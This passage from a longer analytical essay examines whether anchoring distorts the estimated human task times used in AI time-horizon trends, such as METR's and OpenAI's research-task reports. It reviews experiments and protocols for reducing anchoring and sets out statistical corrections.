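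Witkin's *Against the METR graph* also criticizes the choice of people, calling METR's sample very small and biased toward its staff's peers. This mainly affects the level of the series, since a different group would probably be faster or slower on most tasks. It would change the slope only if the groups differed more on long tasks than on short ones.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, probably relies more on estimates for long tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original collection. The same article describes a task's difficulty as the time human testers took to finish it, which is fair for the shorter tasks but was already wrong for most of the long ones in January.

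The update also includes open-ended tasks that don't need a human completion time. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. An anchor on the time scale can't distort this result, but the result also can't be converted into hours and added to the trend.

### The bands for SWE-bench Verified

Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days using the annotators' time bands for SWE-bench Verified, roughly half the 143 days on METR's own tasks. They attributed much of the gap to the annotators' times for the easiest problems, which were far shorter than contractors needed to solve them.

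If the list of bands anchored the annotators, the gap would be harder to explain. With a pull of 0.3 toward the middle of the list, a measured doubling time of 70 days would mean a true one of 49 days, which is even further from 143 days. The contractors attempted too few problems to rule out some anchoring hidden by the larger error in the short times, but anchoring isn't needed to explain the result.

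### Model estimates for WeirdML

WeirdML is a benchmark that tests whether language models can write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, such as recognising a shape among scattered points. Its creator couldn't pay people to attempt the 17 tasks, so he or she asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 to estimate how long the median AI researcher, working without AI, would need to reach each of five scores from 25% to 95% on each task.

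With these estimates as the human times, the 50% horizon of the best models rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 in June 2023 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.8 months (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8). Nobody has timed a person on any of the tasks.

The prompt described the researcher and the available tools in detail and included programs that AI models had written, with their scores. It didn't include time bands or times for other tasks, and the models could answer in any unit. It mentioned several times that the finished program had to run within 2 minutes, which was irrelevant to how long the program would take to write. Goswami and Urminsky found with the jigsaw puzzle that even an irrelevant limit can affect time estimates. Because 2 minutes is so far below most of the answers, even a pull of 0.1 toward it would cut a 38-hour horizon to 19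 hours.

However, the estimates show little sign of a strong pull toward any shared number. The four models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of 10. If an anchor had pulled them together with a strength of 0.6, as in Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiments, they would have differed by a factor of about 300 without it.

The trend also counts against a strong pull. METR's horizons doubled every 4.3 months over roughly the same period. If AI models had improved equally fast on WeirdML, a pull of 0.6 toward a fixed anchor would have produced a doubling time of almost 11 months, far outside the confidence interval. A pull of 0.1 would fit well. However, the assumption of equal improvement may be wrong, because models can improve at different rates on different kinds of work.

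The only check on the size of the models' time estimates comes from the benchmark's creator, who estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. These guesses were lower than the models' estimates by a factor of 3 for a score of 25% and 8 for a score of 95%. Applying the same corrections to all tasks lowers the horizons by a factor of 3 to 8 and lengthens the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8).

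If those guesses are right, the models overestimated the times for long tasks more than for short ones. A single anchor in the middle would have the opposite effect. But the guesses are themselves one person's estimates. The creator doubted the models' figures most at the highest scores, because someone with weeks to spare could find a clever way around the problem, such as labelling the data by hand.

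The way the prompt asked for the five time estimates could also have caused the wide spread. The models gave all five in one answer, from the lowest score to the highest, after a reminder that higher scores usually need more sophisticated methods. A model might have based each estimate on the one before, much as people do when they forecast several periods ahead. If it doubled the time at every step, its estimate for the highest score would be 16 times its estimate for the lowest, whatever the task. Asking about each score in a separate session would be an easy way to test this.

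### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeed at the work OpenAI's researchers give them, rather than at benchmark tasks chosen in advance. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge the sessions and grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. The report doesn't describe any comparison of these estimates with timed human work. It leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes some of the messier tasks.

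OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers March to October and focuses on tasks that agents complete on their own. The success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of 4 to 8 hours.

METR's formula can turn these percentages into rough horizons. Take the geometric midpoint of each band, 2.83 and 5.66 hours, and find the curve that passes through both success rates:

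| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months, close to the trend on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon hardly grew, and at that rate it would take about 19 months to double.

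The second result is much less reliable. Both bands are far longer than the 80% horizon, so the curve extends well beyond the data. If October's success rate for the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes and its doubling time about 6 months. The 50% horizon would have changed only from 2.2 to 2.3 hours. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

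The kind of work affects success at least as much as its estimated length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the inference and serving systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists success rates for broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

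If researchers gave agents more of the easier kinds of work, the success rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article, OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved. The article gives a success rate of 72% for answering technical questions. OpenAI's September report notes large increases in these uses, technical help and monitoring, between January and August. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could have made the work within each band harder. We can't tell which change had the larger effect.

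Anchoring could affect the classifier's time estimates in two ways. If the classifier chooses from a list of bands, it may pick the middle ones too often. If it reads the agent's session before estimating how long a person would take, the session's length may also act as an anchor. An agent that gets stuck produces a long record, which could make the task look long for people as well. Failures would then collect in the longer bands and make the agent look worse at long tasks than it is.

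An anchor of this kind would also change as agents improve. With a pull of 0.3, halving the time an agent spends on a task would lower the estimate of a person's time by 19%. Some tasks would move into a shorter band even though they would take a person as long as before. The shorter bands would gradually fill with harder tasks, so the success rate would appear to grow more slowly than it did.

### Naam's case against the charts

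The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's reports and similar data from Google to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. His comparison uses 80% horizons. The longest on METR's benchmark was about 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. Forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate horizons for newer systems, because each 5-point gain on the index has come with roughly one doubling of the 80% horizon.

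Naam estimates that on real work, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Based on the index, forecasters would expect horizons 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

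Part of the gap probably arises because the two measures are based on different groups of people. METR mostly times skilled people who are new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers work on systems they know. If newcomers need an extra 1 to 1.5 hours, as METR's contractors did on its own software, a task that takes an insider 16 minutes would take them 76 to 106 minutes, or five to seven times as long. That would leave a further gap of about the same size unexplained. Naam accepts that METR expected a difference of up to ten times between newcomers and experts, but objects that the actual gap is larger.

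An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete. Suppose one task in ten is impossible because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. To succeed at 80% overall, the agent must complete 89% of the rest, or odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. With October's slope of 0.66, this cuts the horizon to just over a third of its length. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upward for this reason, and he reports that the remaining uncertainty doesn't change his main conclusions.

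Anchoring is a poor explanation for the 33-fold gap. If the classifier's estimates lean toward 2 hours with a pull of 0.3, a measured horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a true one of about 7 minutes, and the gap is larger than Naam thinks. If they lean toward 10 minutes, about how long agents often work on a task, the true horizon is about 20 minutes, which narrows the gap only slightly.

A pull toward a fixed anchor also doesn't explain the slow growth of the 80% horizon. To make a doubling time of 4 months look like 19 months, the pull would have to be about 0.8. A pull that strong would slow the apparent growth of the 50% horizon equally, yet the success rates in OpenAI's November report imply that this horizon doubled about every 5 months. More likely, agents improved a lot on some kinds of research and little on others, which flattened the success curve and held back the 80% horizon.

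Naam seems largely right that the level of a horizon measured on benchmark tasks is a bad guide to how long a researcher can leave an agent alone. His point about growth is weaker because it depends on an 80% horizon that small changes in the data can shift substantially. It also depends on researchers continuing to delegate similar tasks. If they give better agents harder work of the same estimated length, success rates will understate the improvement.

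In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites an article by Naam as a reason to distrust extrapolated trends. METR's open-ended tasks also suggest that performance on automatically scored tasks doesn't carry over fully to work that needs judgement.

The main evidence on the other side is a METR investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution probably accounted for most of the increase. This estimate uses a capability index, so an anchor in estimated task times would not affect it directly. But some key findings are redacted, and Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which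 higher spending appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Both findings could be true. An agent that fails half the time is still useful if failures are easy to spot and the researcher can start several attempts at once. In OpenAI's September report, a person intervened at least once in over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. Naam measures how well agents do without that help, while METR's investigation covers the pace of research with people still involved.

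### Estimates made from finished work

Researchers have also used language models to estimate, after work is complete, how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) used a model to read transcripts of sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By May 2026, 80.6% of the individual users in its sample had made at least one request that the model estimated would take a person more than 30 minutes, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than 8 hours. OpenAI describes these thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

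Random error is a bigger problem for this measure than for a median, because one overestimated request is enough to put a user over a threshold. Suppose a user makes only short requests, but the model wrongly puts 1% of such requests above 8 hours. The user has a 10% chance of appearing to have made an 8-hour request after 10 requests, and a 39% chance after 50. People who use Codex more often would therefore seem to give it longer tasks, so heavier use could explain part of the rising trend.

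Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, studied 41 core contributors to Codex's code. It had models estimate how long each merged pull request (a finished set of changes accepted into the code) would take an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 represented more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

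In its study, Epoch AI asked estimators how many hours one engineer, working alone with an editor, a compiler, documentation and a web browser, would need to produce only the changes in the final version. This detail should prevent some of the confusion that a vague question would cause. Giving the estimators more tools and context changed their answers by a median of 0%. This result is a check of consistency, not accuracy, because an estimator could be consistently wrong. A median of zero is also compatible with large changes in both directions on individual pull requests.

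The estimators read the history of each pull request, which may contain an anchor because it normally records when the engineer saved each set of changes. If AI helps engineers work faster, these times get closer together, and a model that shifts its estimates toward the visible duration would increasingly underestimate how long the work would take without AI. The true rise would then be larger than the measured rise from 2% to 8%.

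Epoch AI's threshold is also unusual because the level matters as much as the trend. Nobody can do more than 24 hours of work in a day unaided, so a day with a higher estimate looks like proof that AI helped. If all the estimates were twice as high as they should be, the threshold would correspond to 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer can do without AI. The increase over the year would still need an explanation, but a day above the threshold would no longer show that AI helped.

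METR (2026) used a model estimator for a different purpose in a study of expenditure horizons. An expenditure horizon is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% increase in speed, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

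The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from only two contributors, who were recalling their work instead of timing it. They said most of their time went into ideas that failed. An estimate based only on the successful changes could easily omit that time, so the match with the model's figure is a little surprising. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

An error in the 16-hour estimate would change the expenditure horizon by roughly the same factor. Suppose an agent's gains level off at 1.5%, about what Opus 4.8 achieved. Matching this with human work would cost 1.5 × $2,500, or $3,750. If a 1% improvement takes people 32 hours instead, the cost and the agent's horizon both double. The ranking of the agents would stay the same, as would the finding that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because METR measured the gains directly.

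### Where anchoring could affect the level or the slope

None of these studies shows that anchoring distorted its results. The table gives a judgement of how likely it is in each series and what it would affect:

| Series | Source of the human times | Anchoring | What it could distort |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, tasks under 8 hours | Mostly timed people | Unlikely | Little |
| METR, tasks of 8 hours or more | Mostly experts' estimates | Possible | Level and slope for the newest systems |
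| SWE-bench Verified | Annotators choosing bands | Possible, but a larger error hides it | Level and slope |
| WeirdML | Four language models | Possible, but a strong pull is unlikely | Mainly level |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Estimates in an automated classification | Possible | Level and slope |
| OpenAI's Codex users | A language model reading transcripts | Possible | Level and slope |
| Epoch AI's Codex study | Language models reading code histories | Possible | Level and slope |
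| METR's expenditure horizons | Two contributors and a language model | Possible | Level only, as there is no trend |

The risk to the slope is greatest where the anchor could change as the AI systems do. WeirdML uses one set of estimated times for every system, so the anchor stays the same even if it is wrong. OpenAI and Epoch AI estimate the times of new work as it arrives, and the records of that work may look different each month because the agents have improved. METR falls between these cases. It uses the same times for all the systems it tests on a given collection, but each new collection has longer tasks, and it has the fewest measured times for those tasks.

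## Reducing and correcting the pull

Psychologists have tested several ways to weaken an anchor while people are estimating. Researchers have given less attention to correcting the estimates afterwards, but this may suit language models well, because a researcher can ask a model the same question many times in separate sessions.

### Warnings and rewards

The cheapest remedy is to tell people about anchoring and ask them to resist it. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, tried this with 408 students who knew little about the question, which was how many physicians the local phone book listed. A control group saw no anchor. The others copied down an identification number of about 1,930 and judged whether the number of physicians was higher or lower. Most of them also read a warning that a number in their heads could influence their answers. These are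 some of the mean estimates, with the pull they imply on a log scale:

| Group | Mean estimate | Approximate pull |
|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 219 | – |
| Anchor, before any warning | 745 | 0.56 |
| Anchor, after a warning that large numbers raise estimates | 487 | 0.37 |
| The same, with a warning that also mentioned the identification number | 539 | 0.41 |
| Anchor, after a false warning that large numbers lower estimates | 641 | 0.49 |

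Every group that saw the anchor gave significantly higher answers than the control group, with or without a warning. The differences between the anchored groups weren't significant, but with only about 45 students in each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings. The students who averaged 745 then read a warning and could change their answers. They lowered their answers significantly, but not enough. Wilson and colleagues think people can't observe how far an anchor has shifted their answers, so they have to guess how much to correct and usually guess too little.

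Some students said the number had no effect on them, yet their mean estimate was 365, which implies a pull of about 0.23. A manager therefore can't eliminate the pull by asking forecasters whether a figure influenced them and dropping those who say yes.

In another experiment, 58 students could win dinner for two by giving the most accurate answer, either to the question about physicians or to an unrelated one about varieties of rice. The prize also made no detectable difference to the anchor's effect on the estimates of physicians. But it made students competing on that question more confident in their own resistance. They thought the number had influenced them less than it influenced other people. The experiment was small, but its result fits the finding by Simmons and colleagues that rewards help mainly when people know which way to adjust.

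*Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, a review for health economists, reports conflicting evidence for warnings and training as remedies but consistent support for avoiding unnecessary anchors.

### Arguing against the anchor

Thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong has worked better than a warning. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tested the technique on 60 car mechanics and dealers, most with more than ten years' experience. An experimenter posing as a customer drove up in a ten-year-old car and asked whether a dent was worth repairing. He told some experts that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 German marks and told others 5,000, then asked whether that was too high or too low. Before asking for their own valuations, he told half of the experts in each group that a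 friend thought the figure was wrong (too low if it was 2,800, too high if it was 5,000) and asked for arguments against the figure.

| | Customer's figure was 2,800 | Customer's figure was 5,000 | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

The gap shrank by two-thirds. Each mean came from only 15 experts, so the remaining gap could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 800 marks, and the size of the benefit is uncertain.

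It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from the reasons. The friend's opinion was itself a hint, and it always pointed away from the anchor. Experts who gave more reasons against the high price tended to give lower valuations, which suggests the reasons mattered, but the correlation was weak, and there was no such correlation for the low price.

In a second experiment, without the friend, 31 students estimated the probability that Chancellor Kohl would win the next German election and that an opposition politician would become a candidate, after comparing each probability with 20% or 80%. They read that these numbers were random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, others three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest none. The reasons moved the estimates in the expected direction, but the gap between estimates made after the two anchors didn't change significantly.

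This makes sense because everyone in a group argued for the same side, whichever anchor they had seen. If every programmer has to explain on a form why a job might take longer than expected, all the estimates will probably rise, but the gap between those who saw 2 hours and those who saw 20 may stay the same. To narrow that gap, people have to argue against the particular number they saw.

Arguing against an anchor can overcorrect for it. Students who saw 80% and argued that the event would not happen gave estimates 0.26 standard deviations below average, while those who saw 20% and argued that it would were 0.12 above, so the group with the high anchor gave the lower estimates. Each figure comes from only ten answers, so this may be chance, but Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer also acknowledge that considering the opposite can distort a judgement that was accurate before.

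They describe an earlier experiment by Chapman and Johnson with a clearer result. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. Giving one reason that went against this number eliminated its effect on their forecasts, but giving a reason that agreed with it did not. A forecaster rarely knows whether a reference figure is too high or too low, so asking for reasons on both sides seems sensible, though these experiments didn't test that.

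### Extremes before the centre

Another approach is to let the forecaster supply every number. Organisations that need estimates from specialists sometimes use an expert-elicitation protocol, a fixed procedure for asking questions and combining the answers. Two such protocols, SHELF and IDEA, ask for the extremes before the best guess.

In SHELF, as O'Hagan (2019) describes it in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, each expert privately writes down a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that a true value outside them would be very surprising. The facilitator then asks the experts to imagine hearing that the true value is just outside their range. Anyone who would believe this should widen the range. Next, each expert gives a median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, and then divides the range on each side of the median into two equally likely parts. SHELF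 is meant for groups, but according to its website, a single expert can use it with trivial changes.

In the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues explain in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that starting with the extremes encourages people to consider evidence for unusual outcomes and stops them from anchoring on their best guess.

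An experiment by O'Hagan shows why the numbers should come from the expert. He asked people on his training courses for the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and for the probability that there were more than 2 million. He randomly assigned the order of the questions, and about 90 people answered in each order. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, for both questions.

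A person's own lower and upper limits can still act as anchors. O'Hagan argues that they pull the median in opposite directions and should roughly cancel, but he doesn't test this. If the two pulls are equal on a log scale, they cancel exactly only when the median is at the geometric midpoint of the limits. Suppose a programmer would have said 8 hours, but her limits are 4 and 64 hours because a few things could go badly wrong. The geometric midpoint is 16 hours. If the limits together pull her answer 20% of the way there on a log scale, she will say about 9.2 hours. A bad reference figure could cause a much larger error.

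The evidence on the order of questions is mixed. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite research in which IDEA's four questions reduced overconfidence, but overconfidence concerns the width of a range, not the pull on its centre. Block and Harper found that people gave better ranges when they wrote down their own best guess first, the opposite of IDEA's order. The evidence for asking for more than a single number is better, since Holm and colleagues found a much weaker anchoring effect when people drew a histogram of hotel prices.

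### Estimating first and looking afterwards

Hiding every reference figure would reduce anchoring, but it would also throw away information. A record of similar jobs usually deserves some weight, even when it is less reliable than a programmer's own estimate. A forecaster who doesn't know how often similar projects finished on time lacks a base rate, which is often the best evidence available for a new project.

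In SHELF, experts review a dossier of evidence before they make estimates, so that they don't rely only on what they happen to remember. For IDEA, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend holding back background data until everyone has made a private estimate, because experts may anchor on it even when it's irrelevant. O'Hagan writes that no adequate experiment has shown which protocol is the most accurate, and that few people are working on the question.

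IDEA's order seems better when there is one prominent figure, because it leaves a record of what people thought without it. Suppose a programmer privately estimates 8 hours, then learns that a similar job took 2 hours, and revises her estimate to 6. The weight she gave the new figure is

$$\frac{\ln(6/8)}{\ln(2/8)} \approx 0.21$$

The manager can compare this with how reliable such figures have been. She can also average all the private estimates herself, then include the reference figure once, with whatever weight it deserves beside that average. This prevents 25 programmers from each relying on the same faulty figure.

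In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to forecast conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Participants made private estimates, saw the anonymous estimates and comments of others in their group, discussed them by email, and could then revise their own. Of the 58 who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those became more accurate overall.

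Part of the benefit came from correcting misunderstandings. During the discussion, one participant wrote that their forecast of 60 starfish per survey tow was wrong and corrected it to 0.6, while the true figure was 0.14. Group averages improved less than individual forecasts. When a group's average changed, it moved closer to the truth only about half the time, although six of the eight groups were slightly more accurate overall.

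The study had no control group that revised its estimates without seeing anything new, so a second attempt alone might have helped. Participants also saw one another's estimates, which isn't quite the same as seeing a base rate. Theocharis and Harvey cite other studies in which taking advice improved forecasts, so the approach has some support beyond this study.

People also held on to their first answers, typically changing only 3 of 13 best guesses. A private estimate can itself become an anchor and lead people to give later evidence too little weight. This is a good reason to combine the estimate and the reference figure with a formula when there are enough past results to set the weights.

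### Testing a model estimator

A language model can give an independent estimate more easily than a person can. If the researcher switches off any stored history, a new session carries over nothing from earlier ones, so the same model can estimate a task both with and without a reference figure. The parts of the procedure proposed below rest on the experiments and algebra described so far, but nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on estimates of human task time.

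Start by giving the model the same tasks with no reference times, and then with three different lists of bands:

| Centre of the list | Bands |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Under 4 minutes, 4 to 15 minutes, 15 to 60 minutes, 1 to 4 hours, over 4 hours |
| 4 hours | Under 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, 2 to 8 hours, 8 to 32 hours, over 32 hours |
| 32 hours | Under 4 hours, 4 to 16 hours, 16 to 64 hours, 64 to 256 hours, over 256 hours |

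Each list is about eight times as long as the one before. The model should answer with a number, because an answer in bands could hide or exaggerate the effect. Each version should be run in its own session, in random order. The lists shouldn't include example tasks, since moving an example to a longer band would misinform the model about how long that kind of work takes.

Here are invented results for three software tasks, with the times that skilled people needed in the last column:

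| Task | No reference times | 30-minute list | 4-hour list | 32-hour list | Timed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a date format | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Write an import tool | 4 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| Rebuild a billing system | 32 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours | 64 hours |

For the date format, the logarithmic index between the shortest and longest lists is

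$$w = \frac{\ln(2 \text{ hours} / 30 \text{ minutes})}{\ln(32 \text{ hours} / 30 \text{ minutes})} = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln 64} = \frac{1}{3}$$

The other two tasks give the same result. Averaging the answers from the three lists wouldn't remove the pull, because their geometric mean equals the answer from the 4-hour list. Short tasks would still look too long and long tasks too short.

Real answers would be noisier. If a model's answers to the same question typically vary by a factor of two, 50 tasks would be enough to estimate w to within about 0.07. Calculating w separately for the step from 30 minutes to 4 hours and the step from 4 to 32 hours would also be useful, because if the two values differ a lot, a single w doesn't describe the pull.

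If the prompt explains that the bands are random, any pull toward them is bias. Researchers should also run the test with their usual wording, because that is the wording that affects their own estimates. If the pull is close to zero, they can safely keep the bands. If it is large, they might remove the bands, but this could make the estimates worse. In Çalıklı and Alhamed's experiments, GPT-4's median estimate of 4,000 hours came from the question without a work period. Researchers can find out which version is more accurate only by timing people doing the work.

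Whichever version researchers choose, they should keep the prompt and the model the same for the whole series. If either has to change, they should re-estimate all the old tasks and recalculate the earlier results, because the switch could otherwise look like progress.

In a January 2026 note, a main author of METR's time-horizon paper similarly considers consistency the most important thing when timing people. Reasonable choices about whom to time and how to average the results can change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25.

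When the model reads a record of finished work, researchers should also remove timestamps and any mention of how long the AI agent took. Otherwise the anchor can change as agents get faster, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Correcting the series with timed tasks

The band test measures only the pull of the bands. In the invented results, the estimates without reference times were wrong too, at 30 minutes for a 15-minute task and 32 hours for a 64-hour one. To find the total error, researchers have to time people on a random subset of the tasks and fit a line to the logarithms:

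$$\ln T = a + b \ln \hat{T}$$

Here T is the measured human time and $\hat{T}$ is the model's estimate. Suppose the series uses the 4-hour list. Its estimates are 1, 4 and 16 hours, and people took 15 minutes, 4 hours and 64 hours. Each time the estimate rises by a factor of 4, the measured time rises by a factor of 16, so b is 2. The corrected time is

$$4 \text{ hours} \times \left(\frac{\hat{T}}{4 \text{ hours}}\right)^2$$

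The researchers would apply this formula to every task and recalculate the horizons. A measured doubling time of 8 months would become 4 months. Correcting only for the pull of 1/3 would give 5.3 months. If the data were compatible with any b from 1.6 to 2.4, the corrected doubling time could be from 3.3 to 5 months, and the researchers should report the full range.

Expert elicitation uses a similar method. In Cooke's protocol, which O'Hagan also describes, experts answer some questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well get more weight in the final estimate. If the estimates come from a language model, the times for these test tasks should be unpublished, because the model may have read published ones in training.

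Random error complicates the correction. Suppose there are two tasks of each length, and the model's estimate is twice as high as before for one and half as high for the other:

| Timed people | Model's estimates for the two tasks |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 30 minutes and 2 hours |
| 4 hours | 2 hours and 8 hours |
| 64 hours | 8 hours and 32 hours |

The fitted b falls from 2 to 1.45. Random error spreads out the estimates but not the true times, so the same change in the true time now corresponds to a larger change in the estimate, and the line is flatter. In general, random error multiplies b by the share of the variation in log estimates that isn't random error. That share is 73% here, and 0.73 × 2 is about 1.45.

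So b doesn't measure only how much the estimator compresses the range of times. The flatter line is still better for correcting individual tasks, because the highest estimates tend to be overestimates. A b of 2 would change the estimate of 32 hours to 256 hours, while a b of 1.45 changes it to about 82, much closer to the 64 hours that people took. Averaging several answers from the model reduces the error that varies between sessions, but not a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time.

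If the researchers could time people only on the four shorter tasks, the fitted b would be 1, which would suggest that the range needs no correction. The formula would turn the estimate of 32 hours into 16, although the task took people 64. The estimator treats short and long tasks the same way in this example. The error comes from choosing tasks by how long they really took, which leaves out the long tasks with moderate estimates. Researchers can avoid it by sorting tasks by their estimates and picking some at random from each part of the range, including the longest.

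A correction fitted to short tasks can also fail on long ones if the estimator behaves differently on them. It may know less about month-long projects and rely more on the reference times. Small errors in b also have a larger effect as estimates get further from the middle of the timed tasks. If b is too low by 0.2, the corrected time for a task whose estimate is three doublings above that middle will be too short by a factor of about 1.5.

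According to the METR note, even errors that depend on a task's length shouldn't change the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks' lengths cover a range of about 10,000 to 1. If the error grew steadily along that range and reached a factor of two for the longest tasks, the slope would change by only about 8%. But recent systems differ mostly on long tasks, and an error that grew to a factor of two between 1 and 16 hours would change the slope by 25%. The note credits Tom Cunningham of METR with pointing out that a systematic error in the time estimates for those tasks could distort the measure of how much progress sped up in 2025.

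Timing people on long tasks is expensive. At $150 an hour, the rate in METR's expenditure study, one attempt at each of ten 32-hour tasks would cost $48,000. Some people would also give up. If researchers drop those attempts, the remaining times will tend to be too short, which will bias the correction. Survival analysis, a statistical method for incomplete durations, can use an attempt that someone abandons after 20 hours for lack of progress as evidence that the task takes more than 20 hours. METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the length of the task, so researchers would also need to record why each person stopped.
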